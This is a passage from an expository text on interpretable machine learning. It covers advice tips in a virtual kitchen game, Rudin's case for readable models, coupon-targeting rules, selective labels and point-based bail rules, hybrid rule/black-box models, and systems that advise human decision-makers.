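| Most frequent difference | Chef should chop once | Sous-chef should plate twice |

In the disrupted version, every group saw "chef should never plate" during the first two rounds, so the groups differed only after the chef left. All players earned a bonus for speed and nothing for following a tip, which avoids the payment problem in the flowchart experiments.

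With the full kitchen, players who had the program's tip finished the last round in 22.5 steps on average, significantly faster than each of the other groups, and 35% of them found an optimal solution, compared with 24% to 29% in the other groups. The tip helped more after the chef left. Players who had it finished the last round in 37.1 steps, again significantly faster than every other group, and 19% of them played optimally, compared with less than 1% in each of the others. Players without a tip needed four rounds to get as fast as the tip group was in its first round without the chef.

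The tips from earlier players helped, but less. "Strategically leave some workers idle" is true but doesn't identify the workers. "Server should cook once" moves people closer to the optimal strategy, but in that strategy the server cooks twice. When the earlier players chose this tip, 28% voted for it and another 24% voted for "server should never cook". They had learned from playing with the full kitchen that the server is a poor cook, but that was no longer a good reason to keep the server from cooking.

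The tip "Sous-chef should plate twice" is part of the optimal strategy, but players who saw it were slower than players who saw no tip. Bastani and colleagues suggest it didn't help because it concerns the end of the round, when it is too late to fix the main delay, cooking. A tip that correctly describes part of the optimal policy can still be bad advice for someone who doesn't follow the rest, and this result is the study's clearest evidence for choosing advice by its effect on people.

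The researchers think advice from other people may work better than their method when the best strategy is intuitive, or too complex to discover even with a tip.

### Learning more than the tip

After the chef left, players were less likely to follow the tip "server should cook twice" than the earlier players' tip to have the server cook once, probably because cooking twice seemed wrong. The share who followed the cook-twice tip more than doubled over the four rounds. Players without a tip had the server cook once about as often as those who had been told to, so the earlier players' tip mostly described what people would have done anyway.

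Players who saw the tip "server should cook twice" also learned parts of the optimal strategy that the tip did not mention. They became more likely than the other groups to have the sous-chef plate twice and the server chop once. Players who saw the tip about the sous-chef's plating learned to follow it but did not discover the rest of the strategy.

Bastani and colleagues conclude that players combined the tip with their own experience to find new strategies. Some of the change may have needed little insight, because while the server is cooking two burgers, the sous-chef is the only other worker who can do the plating, so following the tip makes the other choices more likely. But nearly a fifth of this group found a perfect schedule, which requires more than having the server cook. As with the flowcharts, players could see the tip until the end, so the study can't show whether they would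 remember the strategy without it or could adapt it to a different kitchen.

A follow-up experiment with 1,496 people tested whether getting more players to follow the tip would improve their times. During the first two rounds without the chef, the researchers paid some players to follow the tip, told others that high-performing players had done so, and did both for a third group. A fourth group received advice that led up to the tip gradually.

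In the last round, after these incentives had ended, payment raised the share of players who followed the tip by 18% compared with the tip alone, but saved only 0.4 steps. Payment combined with the message about other players raised the share by 13% and saved 0.01 steps. The message alone raised it by 8% without measurably improving speed, and the gradual approach did not meaningfully raise it.

The flowcharts cover every click, so a player who follows one exactly earns what the rule earns. A tip covers only one decision in a longer plan, and a player who follows it without understanding why may waste the advantage in the next few steps. High compliance is therefore weaker evidence of success for a tip than for a complete strategy, and researchers also need to measure the results of people's decisions.

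## Copying the decision-maker or fitting the outcome

The virtual kitchen researchers chose each tip for its effect on players' results, not for how well it described an expert. Similarly, if a hospital's records show which patients later became seriously ill, an analyst can use the same search methods to fit a readable rule to those outcomes rather than to the doctors' decisions. A rule fitted to the decisions may be more consistent than the doctors, as the models of clinical judges were, but it also repeats any mistake the doctors regularly make.

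### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that organisations should make high-stakes decisions with a readable model fitted to outcomes instead of a black box accompanied by a readable explanation. Cynthia Rudin is a computer scientist who helped develop CORELS and GOSDT.

Rudin argues that a separate explanation of a black box must sometimes be wrong, because if it always matched the black box, nobody would need the black box. If the explanation agrees with the black box 90% of the time, she says, people who can't tell which cases fall in the other 10% can trust neither the explanation nor the black box.

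This is too pessimistic about cases where the two models disagree, because anyone who can run both will notice. It is harder to notice when a rule reaches the same decision for a different reason. Rudin's example is the news organisation ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS, which fitted a linear model that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not use race. If its scores fall steeply with age among young defendants and more slowly among older ones, a straight line fits age badly, and the linear model's coefficient on race can reflect part of the age effect when racial groups differ in age.

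Rudin also denies that readable models have to be less accurate, at least for records with meaningful features. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the models helped the team find faults in the data, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly. In the more recent *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), however, a black box predicted better, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.917, compared with 0.900 for a readable model fitted to outcomes and 0.895 for a predictor rebuilt from explanations of the black box. The paper treats these small gaps as a reason to keep the black box and explain it. But someone who wants a single readable predictor would have gained nothing here by rebuilding it from those explanations instead of fitting it to outcomes.

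Complicated models also make clerical errors more likely. COMPAS needs more than 130 facts about each defendant. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). The CORELS list predicts about as well with only age, sex and the number of earlier offences.

Rudin proposes that the law should forbid a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task.

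### When the decisions are what people need to understand

These arguments are about which model an organisation should use. They don't help a lawyer or regulator who has to examine a system already in use. A rule fitted to loan repayments describes who repays, so it would not reveal that a bank refuses reliable borrowers from one postcode.

Rudin is also a co-author of the study of Texas magistrates, which copied their bail decisions to examine them. Manchanda and colleagues say they are not proposing to replace judges with algorithms. When they applied different magistrates' trees to the same cases, two of the trees gave different decisions for 94% of defendants aged 24 or under. These are predictions, since the two magistrates did not decide the same cases. Still, a record of who later missed court could not have revealed this difference.

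A rule that matched a black box's reasoning only by chance would usually fail tests in which researchers change one factor at a time. Some critics reject explanations of black boxes altogether and hold that any such match is a matter of chance, a view that *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) summarises and argues against. The critics' claim is too strong for a rule that has passed these tests.

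Sometimes there is no outcome to fit. When people choose the better of two chatbot answers, their preference may be the only standard available.

### The most profitable rule and the closest rule

*Optimal Comprehensible Targeting* (Zhang, 2025) compares two ways for a shop to write a one-sentence policy for mailing coupons. The shop can search directly for the sentence that earns the most, or it can train a black box to maximise profit and then look for the sentence closest to the black box's recommendations.

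Let G be the rule family, Π(g) the expected profit from rule g over the whole population of customers, and g* the most profitable rule in G. Let c be the rule in G that is closest to the black box, by any measure of closeness. Since c belongs to G,

Π(c) ≤ max Π(g) over all g in G = Π(g*)

The closest rule therefore cannot earn more than the most profitable one. This holds however good the black box is, because the proof requires no assumptions about it.

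The rule closest to the black box can earn as much as the most profitable rule. Suppose the analyst measures distance by the profit lost through disagreements, and the black box b makes the more profitable choice for every customer. Rule g then loses Π(b) − Π(g), and minimising this loss is the same as maximising Π(g). If the black box is wrong about some customers, the closest rule may copy its errors. If the analyst only counts disagreements, the closest rule can earn less than the most profitable one even when the black box is always right, as in the delivery robot example.

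A real shop doesn't know Π. It has a sample of customers, and the sentence that earned the most in that sample may have done so by chance. The inequality doesn't determine which of the two sentences will do better with new customers.

### A coupon for 176,961 households

Zhang tested both approaches on data from an experiment by a retailer selling mainly electronics. Before December 2003, the retailer mailed a $10 coupon to a random half of 176,961 households. Because the mailing was random, an analyst can estimate any policy's profit from the households where the retailer happened to do what the policy recommends.

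The rule family consists of sentences whose clauses are joined by "and", "or", or "one or the other but not both". Zhang sets the limit for ordinary conversation at five clauses. With 50 measurements and three predicates for each, there are 243 million possible three-clause sentences, so Zhang added clauses greedily, one at a time. The result may therefore fall short of the g* in the proof. The search produced this policy:

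*Mail a coupon to customers who bought at least two items over the last two Christmas seasons and did not spend $200 or more over the last two springs, or who were in the bottom half of spenders during last year's holiday promotion.*

The table shows estimated profits for households that Zhang kept out of the fitting.

| Policy | Profit per household |
|---|---|
| Black box (a neural network trained to maximise profit) | $3.03 |
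| Three-clause sentence fitted to profit | $2.80 |
| Three-clause sentence fitted to the black box | $2.59 |
| Coupon for everyone | $2.42 |

Zhang calculates that using the readable sentence instead of the black box loses 23 cents per customer, or 7.5%. The sentence fitted to the black box loses 44 cents per customer based on the profits in the table, although the paper gives the loss as 53 cents.

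The order of the two sentences matches the theorem, but the evidence is weak. The standard errors for the black box and the directly fitted sentence are about 25 cents, as large as the gap between them, and Zhang reports no significant difference in profit once the sentence has three clauses. The comparison between the sentences was also uneven because the direct search used 80% of the data, while the other approach used 40% to train the network and another 40% to fit the sentence.

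A black box could even help with data this noisy. Only 3.6% of customers bought anything that December, and half of the purchases were below about $150. Suppose a predicate picks out 400 households, half of which received a coupon. At Zhang's assumed profit margin of 45%, the estimated gain from the coupon would have a standard error of at least about $1.25 per household, while the average gain across all households was only about $0.84 after postage. A black box that also draws on similar customers outside the group might estimate the gain better than is possible from those 400 records alone.

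The directly fitted sentence also shows that fidelity can matter little when the goal is profit. It agreed with the black box on 75.9% of households, while mailing nobody would have agreed on 81.4%. The sentence selected 28,759 households and the black box selected 29,488, with only 9,997 in common. A search that maximized fidelity would have ranked this sentence below mailing nobody, yet it kept about three-fifths of the black box's advantage over mailing everyone.

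### Outcomes seen only for some decisions

Unlike a shop mailing coupons, a court can hardly choose at random whom to release. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody finds out whether that person would have missed a court date. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that a model trained on the recorded outcomes estimates the risk among defendants whom judges released, which may differ from the risk among all defendants.

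Suppose 100 young defendants look identical in the database. Sixty have relatives in the courtroom, a fact the judge sees but the database omits. The judge releases those 60, and six of them miss their court date. If half of the other 40 would also have missed theirs, releasing everyone would have led to 26 missed dates. An analyst who sees outcomes only for the released defendants would apply their 10% rate to all 100 and predict ten.

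One remedy proposed in the 2018 paper is to train the program on people's decisions where they are very consistent, and on outcomes everywhere else. In New Hampshire, for example, defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for release, so there may be no outcomes to learn from. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) applies the same idea when the recorded outcome differs from what people care about, as when arrest records omit unreported crimes. The idea works only if the experts agree because they know something, since judges who share a prejudice can also be consistent.

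*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes another approach, which uses differences between decision-makers. If defendants are assigned to judges roughly at random, the people released by a lenient judge include some whom a strict judge would have jailed, and their outcomes help make up for the missing outcomes of defendants who were jailed.

### A bail rule with two facts

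Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2020), in *Simple rules to guide expert classifications*, fitted a points table to outcomes and compared it with judges' decisions. Their method is called select, regress and round:

1. Select up to k features, adding the most useful one at each step.
2. Fit a regression that predicts the outcome from those features.
3. Rescale the weights so that the largest is M or −M, and round each to a whole number.

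With M = 3, for example, weights of 1.2, 0.7 and −0.3 become 3, 2 and −1.

The researchers had 165,000 cases of non-violent offences from a large American city. A version with five features gave defendants three points for unstable housing, which could harm poorer people. After talking to experts in the prosecutor's office, Jung and colleagues kept only two features:

| Age | Points | Earlier missed court dates | Points |
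|---|---|---|---|
| 18–20 | 3 | None | 0 |
| 21–30 | 2 | One | 2 |
| 31–50 | 1 | Two or more | 3 |
| 51 or over | 0 | | |

The rule releases anyone with three points or fewer. That means everyone who has never missed a date, people aged 31 and over who have missed one, and people aged 51 and over who have missed more than one.

The judges released 69% of defendants without bail, and 13.3% of all defendants missed a court date. The rule would release 79%, and an estimated 13.0% would miss a date. A random forest using all 64 features did almost exactly as well as the two-feature rule. Release rates ranged from about 50% to over 90% across judges. The judges released young defendants with several missed dates about as often as older defendants with one.

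The 79% is a simple count, but the 13.0% is partly an estimate. Jung and colleagues used the actual outcome where the rule agreed with the judge. Where it disagreed, nobody observed what the rule's decision would have led to, so they used a statistical model's estimate, which assumes that the judge knew nothing important that the records omit.

They tested this assumption by imagining an unrecorded trait, such as seeming sympathetic, that doubles a defendant's odds of release and also doubles or halves the odds of missing court. This typically moved the estimates by only half a percentage point. Tripling instead of doubling moved them by about one point. Such a trait could therefore easily erase the 0.3-point improvement in missed dates. The larger result is more robust. Unless judges rely on a trait with an even stronger effect, the court could release ten more defendants in every hundred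 with little or no increase in missed dates. The estimates also assume that judges would always follow the rule, and Jung and colleagues warn that overrides can reduce accuracy.

On 21 other datasets, their tables with up to five features had an average area under the ROC curve of 87%, compared with 92% for random forests, so simplicity does sometimes cost accuracy. To explain why the cost is often small, they treat simplification as random noise added to the full model's scores. If γ is the variance of this noise divided by the variance of the scores within each class, and the scores follow bell curves with equal variance, then

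AUC of the simple rule = Φ(Φ⁻¹(AUC of the full model) / √(1 + γ))

where AUC is the area under the curve and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. On the 21 datasets, γ averaged 0.22, which would lower an AUC of 90% only to about 88%.

Rudin doubts that rounding regression weights usually gives accurate rules. Jung and colleagues compared their rounding method with SLIM, a slower program that Rudin co-developed to search for the best whole-number weights. Both averaged 86% accuracy. The results were nearly identical even on the seven datasets where SLIM found the best possible weights within six hours.

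### Letting the black box keep the hard cases

An organisation can use readable rules for some cases and a black box for the rest, as Wang and Lin (2019) do in *Hybrid Predictive Model*. If a case meets any rule in a positive set, the answer is yes. If it meets none of those but meets a rule in a negative set, the answer is no. All other cases go to the black box. Wang and Lin call the share of cases decided by rules the model's transparency, and their program balances it against accuracy and the size of the rule sets. Rudin's objection doesn't apply to the cases decided by rules, because the rules are an exact description of how those decisions were made.

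The loss of accuracy depends on where the rules take over:

accuracy lost = share decided by rules × (black box's accuracy on those cases − rules' accuracy on them)

*Interpretable Companions for Black-Box Models* (Pan, Wang and Hara, 2020) presents a companion rule list that puts the more accurate rules first. At each rule, the user can accept its prediction or use the black box's instead. In a credit example, one rule covers 40% of customers and lowers overall accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. Two rules cover 70% and lower it by 0.3 points, and covering everyone lowers it by 2.8 points. By the formula above, the rules' accuracy is less than half a point below the black box's on the first 70% of customers, but about eight points below it on the last 30%.

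A list learned from a survey of young people, which predicts delinquency, shows a similar pattern.

| Rule | Share of cases | Rule's accuracy | Black box's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 83.7% | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Second | 6.6% | 66.0% | 69.7% |
| Third | 6.8% | 61.8% | 67.3% |
| Fourth | 2.6% | 52.4% | 71.4% |

Using only the first rule loses nothing, while using all four loses about 1.1 points, almost half of it from the fourth rule. The list also probably contains a mistake. As printed, the first rule applies to children who have been attacked with a weapon, which is very unlikely to be true of 84% of the children, so somebody may have reversed the answers.

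The drawback of this design is that the black box handles the cases where an explanation would be most useful. In the survey, it is right about 93% of the time on the cases covered by the first rule but about 69% on the others. A family contesting a prediction is more likely to come from the second group.

Pan and colleagues also asked 154 people, mostly students, to choose between a rule and a black box whose accuracy varied. About 80% accepted the rule if it lost no more than 4% of the black box's accuracy. At a loss of 5%, roughly another fifth of the participants switched to the black box, but at least 30% still preferred the rule at a loss of 25%. Their answers had no consequences for them, so people with a loan or a diagnosis at stake might choose differently.

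### Advising only where advice will be used

An accurate rule doesn't help if the person making the final decision ignores it. *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2022) presents TeamRules, a system that takes this into account. It needs a record of the person's past decisions and an estimate of how likely they are to accept advice that contradicts their judgment. People are less likely to accept such advice when they are confident in their decision.

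TeamRules looks for rules that minimise

sum over cases of [p × (1 if the team's decision is wrong, otherwise 0) + α × (1 if the team's decision differs from the person's own, otherwise 0)]

The team's decision is the rule's answer if a rule covers the case, and the person's own decision otherwise. The chance that the person accepts advice contradicting their own decision is p, and α is the penalty for the time and effort needed to consider that advice. In use, the system gives advice only if a rule covers the case and p is at least 0.5.

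Suppose a rule contradicts a doctor on a yes-or-no decision and has a probability q of being right. Without the rule, the expected loss is pq, since the doctor is wrong whenever the rule is right. With it, the loss is p(1 − q) + α. Including the rule therefore reduces the loss by

p(2q − 1) − α

With α = 0.2, this gives:

| Chance that the rule is right | Chance that the doctor accepts | Net benefit |
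|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | +0.34 |
| 80% | 30% | −0.02 |
| 60% | 90% | −0.02 |

The system would offer advice only in the first case. In the second, the rule is just as likely to be right, but the doctor probably wouldn't listen.

Wolczynski and colleagues tested TeamRules on three real and two synthetic datasets, and it produced better team results on this objective than other rule-based methods. The people in these tests were simulated, so the experiments don't show whether real experts would accept the advice as predicted.

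The formula also counts every mistake equally and treats a person's reluctance as fixed. If a doctor is confidently wrong about a dangerous condition, a warning may be worth giving even if it has only a 30% chance of success. People can come to accept advice that seemed wrong at first, as the kitchen players did with "server should cook twice". A system that offered only advice likely to be accepted might never have shown them that tip.
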